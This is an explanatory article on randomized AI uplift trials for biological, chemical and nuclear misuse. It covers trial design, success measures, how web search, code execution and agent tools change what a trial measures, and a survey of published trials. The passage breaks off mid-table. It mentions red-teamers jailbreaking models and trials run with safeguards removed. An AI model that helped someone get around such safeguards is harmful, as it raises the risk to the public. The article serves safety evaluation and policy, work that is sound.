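# Web search, file upload, code execution and agent features in AI uplift trials

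## What is an AI uplift trial, and what tools can it provide?

An AI uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task. Researchers randomly assign participants to have access or not, give everyone the same task and compare the results. The uplift is the improvement caused by access. It can be zero or negative, so *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) calls the name a misnomer.

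The AI systems in these trials are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 trials, on subjects from software engineering to medicine. The smallest trial had fewer than 20 participants, the largest nearly 5,000, and the median was 110. Seven of the 16 dealt at least partly with misuse, the risk that a model would help an attacker do something they otherwise couldn't. Biology was the most common subject. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of study in computer security.

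### Arms, success and two ways to count it

Most uplift trials have two groups, called arms. The internet-only control arm may search the web but not use an AI model, while the AI arm gets the model, normally with the same web access. Researchers assign participants at random because people who choose to use AI tools differ in skill and motivation from people who avoid them, and letting participants choose their arm would mix those differences with the effect of the tool. Random assignment makes the arms similar on average, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from what the trial gave them.

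*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually long trial of this type. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience signed up for 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. An independent statistician's program assigned 76 of them to the internet arm and 77 to the AI arm, which could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Each task had a measurable success criterion, such as keeping a batch of cells healthy through three successive transfers. The staff judging the samples received them mixed together, so they could not tell which came from the AI arm.

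Results of this pass-or-fail kind reduce to two proportions. Let $p_1$ be the share of the AI arm that succeeds and $p_0$ the share of the control. Then

$$\text{risk difference} = p_1 - p_0, \qquad \text{risk ratio} = \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

When Hong and colleagues planned their trial, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the three core tasks. That is a risk difference of 21.6 percentage points and a risk ratio of about 2.1, where "risk" is a term from medical statistics that here just means the probability of success. They calculated that roughly 75 people per arm would give them a 90% chance of detecting this difference.

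The risk ratio and the absolute difference can give quite different impressions. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both have a risk ratio of 2, but the first adds one success per hundred people and the second adds forty. Both measures matter for misuse, since a small difference is still important if many people try or if a single success would be catastrophic. The ratio also becomes very imprecise when few people succeed. Only 5 people in the internet arm and 4 in the AI arm completed the core tasks, and the risk ratio of 0.79 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

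The result also depends on who counts as a member of the AI arm. Hong and colleagues kept all 153 people in their main analysis, including the 25 who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and counted those 25 as not having finished. This is an intention-to-treat analysis, which estimates the effect of offering people the models, however much they use them. In this trial, use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments a model processes).

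In many trials, experts grade written work without a pass mark, and researchers compare the groups' average scores. Written tasks are cheaper and safer than bench work, but they don't test hands-on skill.

Some trials have more than two groups. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-group study at Amazon on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse. One group wrote a plan without the model, another wrote with the model from the start, and a crossover group wrote without it on one day and revised with it on another. This design let the researchers separate help in making a plan from help in improving one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding a condition in which the AI works alone, because a person with a model may only pass on the model's own solution.

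### Why developers and governments want the comparison

An alarming answer from a model proves little by itself, since the same information may be on a public web page. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) therefore defined the risk as improvement over existing resources. Its participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4.

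Benchmarks cannot make this comparison, because they test a model on fixed questions, without a user. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to a post from METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI systems. It remained unclear whether the model could help novices do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, can show that such output is possible, but as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out, it does not estimate the effect on a population of users.

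Laws and company policies also call for evidence. Paskov and colleagues list the EU's AI Act, which mandates evaluations of the most capable models, and New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, which require public reporting of safety evaluations. They also list the frameworks in which developers tie their own decisions to risk thresholds. An uplift trial can show whether a model has crossed such a threshold. At Amazon, Gupta and colleagues called an uplift "material" only if it was statistically significant and was at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. When a pre-release model met or came near the threshold, Amazon added safety training, updated its content filter and tested again before wider release.

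Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that somebody has to watch participants directly while they work at a bench. They regard the expense and time as a hard limit on what these laboratory trials can contribute to continuous monitoring.

### The tool loop

In practice, the AI that a trial gives its participants is a particular model version together with its tools, interface, limits and safeguards. The tools vary most from product to product, but they all work through the same mechanism.

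A language model on its own produces output and can do nothing else. It cannot open a web page or run a program. Software around the model does these things on its behalf, in a loop:

1. The software gives the model the participant's question and a list of available tools, with a name, a short description and the details that a request must contain.
2. The model writes either an answer or a tool call. A tool call is a piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in the details, such as the words to search for.
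3. The software recognises the format, checks that the request is within its permissions, and executes it.
4. The software adds the result to the model's context, which is the text and images that the model works from when it produces its next output.
5. The model runs again on the longer context and writes another call or an answer. The loop stops at an answer, or at a limit on steps, time or money.

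Suppose a participant asks how long an opened bottle of growth medium keeps. A chat-only model has no tools, so it answers from its training and the conversation. A model with web search might write a search call, get back a list of titles and addresses, write another call for the manufacturer's page, and answer from its text. The participant may see only the answer and a link.

Trial designers can intervene at most of these steps. They can shorten the list of tools, block certain websites, cap the number of calls, and log every call for later analysis.

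Web search usually consists of two tools, one that returns a list of results and one that fetches a page as text. They give the model information newer than its training data and sources to cite, but they also bring in any errors in the pages. The same query may return different pages a month later, so participants in a long trial may get different search results depending on when they take part.

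With file and image upload, the participant attaches a protocol, a data table or a photograph, and the software adds its contents to the context before the model runs. In laboratory work, an image can show what a novice can't describe, such as the look of a cell culture. When a document is too long for the context, the software uses retrieval, which splits the document into passages, finds those that best match the question by shared words or by a numerical measure of similar meaning, and adds only those to the context. The same method works on a library of documents that the researchers choose. Unlike the web, such a library stays the same for every participant, but if the search misses the passage with the answer, the model has to answer without it.

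With code execution, the model writes a program and the software runs it in a sandbox, a computer environment closed off from other systems. The software adds the results and any error messages to the model's context, so the model can correct the program and run it again before the participant sees anything. This makes arithmetic, statistics and the handling of large data files much more dependable, but code execution cannot check a participant's physical technique, such as how they hold a pipette.

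Deep research is a product feature that runs the search-and-read loop for many rounds, often over dozens of pages, and gives the participant a synthesized report with sources. It adds no new kind of tool call, and the participant has no part in choosing what to read.

A model can control a browser or a whole computer through the screen. The software sends the model a screenshot or a description of the page, and the model's output specifies a click or some typing. The software carries that out and sends a new screenshot. Browser control lets a model fill in a website's forms and press its buttons, whereas search only lets it read the site. The model can therefore use services that offer no other connection, but this takes many small steps, any of which can go wrong.

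Specialist scientific software includes databases, programs that analyse genetic sequences, simulations and, in principle, laboratory machines. OpenAI's researchers mention that a model might one day carry out steps by itself through cloud labs, where automated equipment runs experiments that customers order remotely. Hong and colleagues point to Biomni Lab, a biology-specific system that appeared after their trial, and caution against reading their results as an estimate for models with additional tools.

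### A ladder of configurations

The ladder below orders the usual configurations, and each rung includes everything from the lower rungs. "The system" means the model and the software that runs its tools.

| Rung | What the participant has | Who searches | Who checks | Who executes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The internet only | The person | The person | The person |
| 1 | Plus a chat-only model | The person; the model answers from its training | The person | The person |
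| 2 | Plus web search and file upload | Either one | The system can compare an answer with a source; the person judges the source | The person |
| 3 | Plus code execution and deep research | Mostly the system | The system tests what a program can test; the person judges the rest | The system runs computations; the person does everything else |
| 4 | Plus an agent that acts over many steps | The system | The system checks its steps as it goes; the person reviews the outcome | The system does the computer work; the person sets the goal and does any physical work |

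Rung 0 is the control, which is harder to keep free of AI now that search engines show AI-written summaries. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that researchers allow the control group basic internet access and may then have to restrict certain search engines or websites to keep AI out.

Rungs 3 and 4 may offer nearly the same tools, but a system on rung 4 works for longer without a person. On rung 3, the system finishes a computation or a report and waits for the next instruction. On rung 4, an agent splits a goal into steps and works through them with little human input, perhaps operating a browser or specialist software. If the whole task takes place on a computer, the participant may only have to write the instruction and accept the result, and an AI-alone condition is most informative in this case. If the task takes place at a laboratory bench, a person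 still has to do it by hand unless the system also controls the equipment.

The ladder ranks tools without accounting for model strength, so a strong chat-only model may well help more than a weak agent. Safeguards also vary independently of tools. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and OpenAI gave its expert cohort a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse. Some products don't fit a single rung. For example, a model may accept files but have no web search. In such cases, it is more sensible to list the enabled features than to assign a rung number.

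Participants given a chat-only model may still have web access. OpenAI's study of GPT-4 is on rung 1 because OpenAI switched off browsing and data analysis for security reasons, but everyone in the AI arm still had a browser. A participant with a browser can look up a page, paste its text into the chat and ask about it, in effect doing by hand what the software does in steps 3 and 4 of the loop. The difference between rungs 1 and 2 is therefore largely a matter of time, effort and knowing what to look for, at least where the material is text a person can find and copy.

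A trial measures something different if the AI group has no web browser. Gupta and colleagues write that the group without the model had a traditional search engine "instead", which leaves it unclear whether the model group could also search the web. If it could, their study measures what a model adds to the web. If not, it measures how well a model replaces the web, and it could show little or no uplift even if the model gives real help to people who have both.

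## How does the choice of tools change what a trial measures?

Two trials can correctly test the same model on the same task and still report very different uplift if one gave participants a plain chat window and the other added web search and code execution. The two trials have different estimands. An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, and a full statement of it covers the people, the task, what each group receives, the measure of success and the length of the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template sentence with a slot for each of these, and treats a claim that doesn't fit it as a likely overreach.

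### Three estimands

Hold the people, the task and the measure of success fixed. Let $p_0$ be the probability that a person succeeds with the internet only, $p_C$ the probability with a chat-only model added, and $p_T$ the probability with a tool-enabled version of the same model added. There are then three comparisons to make:

$$R_C = \frac{p_C}{p_0}, \qquad R_T = \frac{p_T}{p_0}, \qquad R_{\text{tools}} = \frac{p_T}{p_C}.$$

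The chat-only effect, $R_C$, measures what the model's training adds for somebody who already has the web. It suits a developer who wants to know whether a new model's knowledge and reasoning are dangerous in themselves. A regulator who worries about the product on sale needs the tool-enabled effect, $R_T$, which measures what the whole product adds, wherever the help comes from.

$R_{\text{tools}}$ is the effect of adding tools for people who already have the model. It matters when a developer is deciding whether to switch on a feature. OpenAI's GPT-4 study had no tool-enabled arm, so it could not measure this effect.

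The ratios multiply, since $R_T = R_C \times R_{\text{tools}}$. A single measurement of the tools' effect can be multiplied into the chat-only result for every later model only if the tools help every model equally. There is little reason to expect this, because a search tool helps a model more if it writes good queries and recognises unreliable pages.

In an invented example, 10% of people succeed with the internet only, 16% with the internet and a chat-only model, and 24% with the internet and a tool-enabled model. In a second version of the trial, 13% of the control group succeeds when its search results include AI-written summaries.

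| | Chat-only against internet | Tool-enabled against internet | Tool-enabled against chat-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates | 16% and 10% | 24% and 10% | 24% and 16% |
| Ratio | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Difference | 6 points | 14 points | 8 points |
| Ratio if the control reaches 13% | 1.23 | 1.85 | 1.5 |
| Difference if the control reaches 13% | 3 points | 11 points | 8 points |

The same model's uplift ratio ranges from 1.23 to 2.4, depending on whether it has tools and whether AI search summaries are available. The summaries halve the chat-only difference, from 6 points to 3, but reduce the tool-enabled difference by only about a fifth.

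The last column doesn't change because it doesn't involve the control group. This assumes that the summaries help nobody in the two AI arms. They might well help the chat-only arm, whose model cannot search. If so, the measured effect of the tools would shrink too.

### What happens to a rule stated as a ratio

Anthropic reported a trial of this kind in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A system card is a developer's document on a model's tests and risks. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders from Deloitte scored the plans against a rubric. The control group had basic internet resources. The others also had Claude with its safeguards removed, the Research tools, and extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The trial therefore tested the model together with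 its tools.

Under the rule, a "total uplift" of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and 5 or more would create significant additional risk. The control group averaged 25% on the rubric, the Sonnet 4 group 42% (a ratio of 1.70) and the Opus 4 group 63% (a ratio of 2.53). Anthropic judged Opus 4 close enough to the 2.8 limit that it could not rule out that the model had reached its ASL-3 threshold, the level at which a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. As a precaution, it released Opus 4 with the stricter protections for that level.

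All the ratios in the invented example fall below 2.8. With a stronger invented model, suppose 20% of people succeed in chat-only form and 30% succeed with tools, while the control stays at 10%. The ratios are then 2.0 and 3.0, so the model is in the acceptable range if the trial is chat-only and outside it if the trial includes tools. If search summaries raise the control to 13%, the ratios are 1.54 and 2.31, and the model is in the acceptable range either way.

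The real trial was just as sensitive to its control group. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4's ratio would have reached the 2.8 threshold, and if it had averaged 30%, the ratio would have been 2.1. Anthropic reports the control score as 25% ± 13%, so shifts of this size are well within the margin of error. The company therefore had good reason to treat 2.53 as too close to the threshold to be conclusive.

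The largest possible ratio also depends on the control score. Nobody can score more than 100%, so with a control average of 25% the ratio cannot exceed 4, and no model could have reached the upper line of 5. The card has an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, no model could have met it either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. Better public tools raise the control score, which puts such thresholds even further above the maximum possible result.

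The ratio of 2.53 compares average rubric scores, whereas the invented example compares chances of success. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so all the groups might have scored zero on a strict pass-or-fail criterion, leaving no ratio to calculate.

The control group's tools also affect the result. Anthropic writes that it measures success relative to what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. A control group using the internet in 2025 may have more than those tools, which would make the measured ratio lower than the one Anthropic's rule refers to.

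A trial can avoid the problem with the control group by using an absolute benchmark instead of a ratio. Anthropic did this in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), for a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training wrote a virology protocol. It would consider the result notable if the AI arm averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of a possible 18. The Mythos arm averaged 4.3, which missed the benchmark regardless of how the control group performed.

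An absolute benchmark doesn't measure uplift, since sufficiently skilled people might meet it without AI. The two kinds of criterion gave different results in the Amazon study. Gupta and colleagues found that model-assisted plans sometimes earned ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but they confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. The choice of tools matters just as much with an absolute benchmark, because the tools directly affect the AI arm's score.

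### Isolating the model or testing the system

Researchers who favour chat-only trials usually say they want to test the model, while those who favour tools say they want to test the system. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and standards documents and found the boundary between the two terms poorly defined. They define a model as trained parameters and an architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

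On this definition, no uplift trial tests a model, because people can only use a model through an interface. Even a chat-only product is a small system, often with hidden instructions and filters. Removing the tools only brings a trial closer to testing the model.

The distinction between a model and the system built around it matters legally. The EU's AI Act gives different duties to the providers of each. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues describe, a court convicted the developers of the AlienChat application over obscene output. It placed the fault with them and not with the underlying model, because components of their system had elicited the output. A trial with a single tool-enabled arm cannot show how much of an uplift comes from the model and how much from the rest of the system. Separating the two also requires a chat-only arm and a larger sample.

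The two sides often appeal to different kinds of validity, so the validity headings in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* help to sort their arguments.

**Construct validity** is whether a study's measures and treatments match the ideas it is meant to study. The guidelines warn against bundling AI with other changes, such as special training for the AI arm, because it is then unclear whether the AI or the training produced the gain. Switching on search, file upload and code execution together creates the same problem, which favours a chat-only AI arm.

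But this depends on what the researchers say they are studying. If the claim is about "access to Claude", and Claude comes with search, then search is part of the treatment and leaving it out is a mistake. The guidelines also list the opposite error, in which researchers test one version of a treatment and draw conclusions about AI assistance in general. They add that a mismatch between tool and task can produce a null result that is weak evidence about AI. This could happen if participants used a chat-only model for a task that depends on analysing a large data file. Construct validity therefore doesn't settle the argument, but it does rule out testing one configuration and drawing conclusions about the other.

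The strongest argument for chat-only trials is **internal validity**, or whether AI access caused the difference between the groups. The analysis assumes that everybody in an arm gets the same treatment. Paskov and colleagues call this intervention fidelity and class it as a problem specific to language models, with weak or no precedent in earlier trials. A company can update its model without notice in the middle of a study, and a tool-enabled system has more parts that can change, including the search index, the websites and the software that runs the code. With a chat-only model, researchers can hold one version fixed, log every conversation in full, and run the same trial again a year later. They can't repeat a trial with live web search exactly, because the web will have changed.

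In a chat-only trial, participants who want a feature they don't have may open another AI product in the browser they are allowed to use, and so partly determine their own treatment. The guidelines recommend activity logs, screen recordings and technical restrictions to find out what participants used, and a chat-only arm probably needs these more than a tool-enabled arm does.

**External validity** is the extent to which a result carries over to other people, settings and AI systems. It is the best reason to run trials with tools enabled. The guidelines list a mismatch between the system studied and the systems in use as a threat to external validity, and a chat-only trial has this mismatch when people use the product with search and file upload.

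Testing only chat also weakens any reassurance from a low result. If tools never make people worse, then $p_T \ge p_C$, and the chat-only effect is a lower limit on the tool-enabled effect. A high chat-only result is then enough to show a risk, but a low one cannot exclude it. A chat-only trial can therefore serve as what Anthropic calls a rule-in evaluation, which aims to show that a model has crossed a threshold, but not as a rule-out evaluation, which aims to show that it has not.

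The assumption that tools never lower performance is plausible but not certain. Researchers interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* often saw participants use the AI less than expected, and some also saw participants overuse it. People who accept a research tool's long report without reading it critically could do worse than people who had to find the web pages themselves.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* put volunteers through a test protocol and concludes that uplift studies should not pursue statistical power or formal hypothesis tests. It argues that they should instead describe how AI changes what people do, and that regulators and designers do not currently face a go/no-go decision that needs one unambiguous answer.

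If they are right, the gap between 1.6 and 2.4 matters less than a record of what participants did with each tool. However, Anthropic faced a yes-or-no decision about safeguards in 2025, and its evidence included a ratio, expert red-teaming and automated tests. Anyone who sets a threshold as a ratio therefore has to specify which one they are using.

### Matching the configuration to the purpose

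To estimate the effect of typical use, a trial should give the AI arm the product as the public gets it, with its default tools and safeguards and no special training. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, argues that researchers should compare AI with the most easily accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet. By the same reasoning, the AI arm should use the product that people can most easily get. A chat-only trial would suit this purpose only if most of the people in question used a chat-only product. It is fine if many participants ignore a tool, because many users ignore it too, and the right estimate is the average over everyone in the arm.

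That average is a poor guide to the worst case. In the invented example, 24% of the tool-enabled arm succeeded. Suppose half of that arm never used the tools and succeeded at the chat-only group's rate of 16%. The other half must then have succeeded 32% of the time. That is 3.2 times the control group's 10%, which is above Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, while the ratio for the whole arm is 2.4.

This calculation assumes the two halves are otherwise alike. The people who choose to use tools may already be more capable, so 3.2 could overstate how much the tools would help the rest. Still, an attacker will presumably look for the best available tools, and a worst-case trial has to allow for that.

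Most of the researchers interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought that participants in tests of maximal capability should have AI training or already be familiar with AI tools. Some participants may not otherwise know that they can upload a photograph of an experiment. These tests may also need models without safeguards.

Even a trial that provides all of this does not produce an upper limit. As METR points out in its post, a trial measures a model's capability in combination with the participants' ability to use it, and outside developers may take months to build the tools that make a new model most useful. Anthropic tried to check for untapped capability in the Mythos Preview trial by adding five runs in which the model worked as an agent with more tools. These runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, against 4.3 for people with the model. The similar results are mildly reassuring, but five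 runs are few, and the agent runs removed the person as well as adding tools, so the difference does not isolate the tools' effect.

To compare successive models, researchers need to change only the model, which is easiest in chat-only trials. But a chat-only series can miss progress that appears only when the model has tools. If 17% of people succeeded with a chat-only successor to the invented model and 34% succeeded when it had tools, the chat-only ratio would rise only from 1.6 to 1.7, while the tool-enabled ratio would rise from 2.4 to 3.4. It is better to give both models the same fixed set of tools and, if the budget allows, add a chat-only arm.

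A change in the control group's results between trials also distorts the comparison. If the control rises from 10% to 13%, the newer model's arm must reach 31.2% to match the old ratio of 2.4. Researchers can instead compare the two AI arms directly if both trials used similar people, the same grading and the same conditions.

In the virology trials, people with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures and people with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, so the newer model appeared to help less. But the Opus 4.5 group had four days to do its 16 hours of work, while the Opus 4.6 group had three. Anthropic notes that such differences in conditions may explain some of the differences in the results.

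## Which tools have trial participants been given?

Researchers have published at least ten trials that compare people with and without an AI model on tasks related to biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear misuse. In OpenAI's trial, the AI arm definitely had no tools, and in four others it definitely had some. The remaining five are hard to classify, usually because their descriptions name the models but not the tools. None of the ten is known to have given participants an agent, the highest level of tool access.

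### 2024: mostly chat windows

The earliest exercise was a 2023 classroom session in which Soice and colleagues had non-scientist students question chatbots. The answers contained dual-use information, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. Gupta and colleagues point out in their review of earlier work that the exercise had no control group, so nobody could tell whether the students would have found the same information on the web.

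In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, an American research organisation, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack on paper using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. The plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 64% of the time if the models made no difference). RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack. But a trial with 15 teams could detect only a very large effect, so a moderate one remains possible.

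RAND's researchers did not name the models. Gupta and colleagues describe the comparison as a model plus the web against the web alone, with no further tools, which suggests rung 1. Safeguards also limited what the AI teams could get. Some teams got refusals and vague or inaccurate answers, and one reported that its model saved time but offered nothing beyond the published literature. RAND then added a team experienced in jailbreaking, or wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. The result therefore applies to early, safeguarded models, probably without tools, and there is no way to tell how much each limit mattered.

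OpenAI's trial, published in January 2024, is the clearest case of a chat-only configuration. In it, 50 biologists and 50 students did written tasks on the stages of creating a biological threat. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than biologists with the internet alone. The difference for students was 0.25 points. OpenAI called this at most a mild uplift and too small to be conclusive. Gupta and colleagues note that the uplift was not significant after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when researchers make many comparisons.

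Gupta and colleagues also list a three-arm trial that Anthropic ran in 2024 with 30 experts, in which Claude 3 gave no significant uplift. One version of the model was "helpful-only", meaning that Anthropic had not trained it to refuse harmful requests. They don't list the tools participants were given. Their account needs some caution, because in the same paper they write that OpenAI and Anthropic worked without control groups, which is wrong for OpenAI.

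Meta's trial in the same year, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024), provided many more tools. Pairs of participants spent six hours planning a fictional chemical or biological attack. The control pairs had the internet. The others also had Llama 3 with web search, PDF reading, code execution and a retrieval library that the researchers had filled with hundreds of relevant scientific papers. This is rung 3 without deep research, which was not yet a commercial product. Meta found no significant uplift, either overall or in any subgroup.

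Meta's AI arm, the best-equipped of 2024, showed no measurable gain, while OpenAI's chat-only arm gained a little. This comparison is poor evidence that tools are useless, because the two trials used different models, people, tasks and scoring. Meta's result also applies only to how well Llama 3 could use its tools.

### 2025: deep research at the desk and at the bench

Deep research products appeared around the turn of 2025, and several trials included them within months. Anthropic ran acquisition-planning trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then for the two Claude 4 models. In the Claude 4 trial, the AI groups had Anthropic's Research tools, which search and read as deep research products do. The uplift ratios were 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, describe the uplift in both trials as notable,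 but criticise the samples of 8 to 10 people as extremely small.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had done laboratory bench work, had about three days to make common laboratory bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five of them had only the internet. The other five also had ChatGPT o1, which they used by typing at a terminal, and the researchers encouraged them to use its deep research mode.

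On the first attempt, 3 of the 5 people in the AI arm completed all three days' work, compared with 1 of 5 in the control arm. Most of the difference arose on the second day, when participants had to grow a colony of the bacteria to the right density and switch on production of the protein. Of the people with AI, 3 of 5 managed this, compared with 1 of the 4 control participants who got that far.

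If o1 had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. The second attempts don't make the result clearer, because the reported numbers conflict. One more person succeeded in each arm, which would bring the totals to 4 of 5 with o1 and 2 of 5 in the control arm, but the researchers report 3 of 5 for control. They also offered help to anyone who was stuck, including help writing another prompt, so the AI arm had ChatGPT plus some expert coaching in using it. The researchers regard the result only as consistent with uplift, which seems right.

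At about the same time, Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger study, a collaboration between Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Their 57 novices worked entirely on computers. The tasks came from eight benchmarks and included multiple-choice questions on virology, short written answers, and long problems that required programming. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

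The AI arm used a platform that connected to a range of models, including o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude Opus 4 added midway. Participants could switch between models, compare their answers, and use Gemini Deep Research up to once an hour. That limit is loose for a 13-hour problem, but a participant answering a series of short questions could use Deep Research for only a few of them. These tools put the trial somewhere between rungs 2 and 3.

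People with AI were "4.16 times more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the interval is for an odds ratio, and odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so people with AI gave roughly three and a half times as many correct answers, or 12 more per hundred questions. Even the low end of the interval is a clear improvement. The gap at Los Alamos was wider (40 points on the first attempt), but with only ten people it could easily be chance.

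The effect varied a great deal between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 |
| A coding task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 0.167 | 0.778 |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 |

The last row shows the only benchmark on which the AI arm did not do better. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to giving every participant the key scientific paper, which removed the need to find it.

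The trial's design makes the headline figure less certain. Only the 47 participants with a science or engineering background were randomly assigned to an arm. The other 10 alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without it, serving as their own comparison. Participants also knew which condition they were in, as they do in all these trials, and this may have affected how hard they tried.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The novices had much longer on at least some tasks, so the comparison may overstate their advantage.

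The study cannot show what Deep Research contributed, because everyone in the AI arm had it. Standalone models often scored higher than novices using models, so the participants probably had capable enough AI. Safeguards did not hinder them much either, since 89.6% of those with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past them.

### Two larger trials with uncertain tools

Hong and colleagues ran the biggest laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, with 153 novices. The AI arm could use the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT families, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and received new models as the companies released them. Participants could switch between models or use several at once.

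Hong and colleagues do not state whether the models' own web search, code execution or deep research were available. The four-hour course on using language models that all participants took before randomisation covered image tools and reading documents, and 60% of the AI arm uploaded images during the trial. This suggests that the AI arm had at least part of rung 2, but the available tools could have been anything from a chat window with image upload to nearly all of rung 3.

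On the main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, the AI arm did slightly worse than the control (5.2% against 6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the non-profit organisation that ran the trial, gives the results for each task:

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes with a pipette | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
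| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production, with a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |

Cell culture had the largest gap, and people with AI also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this pooled analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome, which they had chosen in advance. But the main outcome was not very informative either, because with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

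Participants in the AI arm used their models heavily, averaging 23 prompts a day, but those who used them more did no better at cell culture. Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Any extra tools would have had to help with tasks that novices apparently learned best by watching someone do them.

The trials by Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both took place in 2025, and both gave novices o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues found three to four times as many correct answers, while Hong and colleagues found a modest gain at best. Deep Research may explain part of the difference, if Hong and colleagues did not provide it. The type of task probably explains more, because a model's answer can be the finished product when the task is a question on a screen, but a participant at a bench still has to carry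 the answer out by hand.

Gupta and colleagues describe a still larger Amazon study, with 527 participants, but they give the least information about tools and do not state whether the model could search the web, read files or run code. Each group had six hours to write a plan, and the crossover group returned for four more hours to revise with the model's help. Facilitators called the model FarSite so that nobody would recognise the developer.

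Participants held 6,829 conversations containing 27,766 prompts and responses, or about two questions and two answers per conversation. That works out to about 19 short conversations for each of the 353 AI-assisted plans. Participants seem to have used the AI more to look things up than to hand over long assignments, although these averages could hide a few people who used it very differently.

Only the radiological domain met Amazon's criterion for material uplift. Biology and nuclear smuggling showed none, and in chemistry the model improved the non-scientific parts of existing plans but not the science. In at least one domain, the model had significant but opposite effects on new plans and revised plans, so a trial that tested only one kind of help would have been misleading. When Amazon retested the model with added safeguards, the model no longer crossed any threshold.

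In 2026 Anthropic also published the virology protocol trials described in the previous section, in which people with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures. The runs without people used an agent with more tools, so the participants presumably didn't have all of those tools.

### The trials side by side

The table lists the trials in roughly chronological order. "At least 1" means the AI arm had a model but the rest of the configuration is uncertain.

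| Trial | Participants | Task | Model and tools in the AI arm | Rung | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | 15 teams | Written attack plan | Unnamed models from summer 2023, plus the web; no other tools listed | Probably 1 | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
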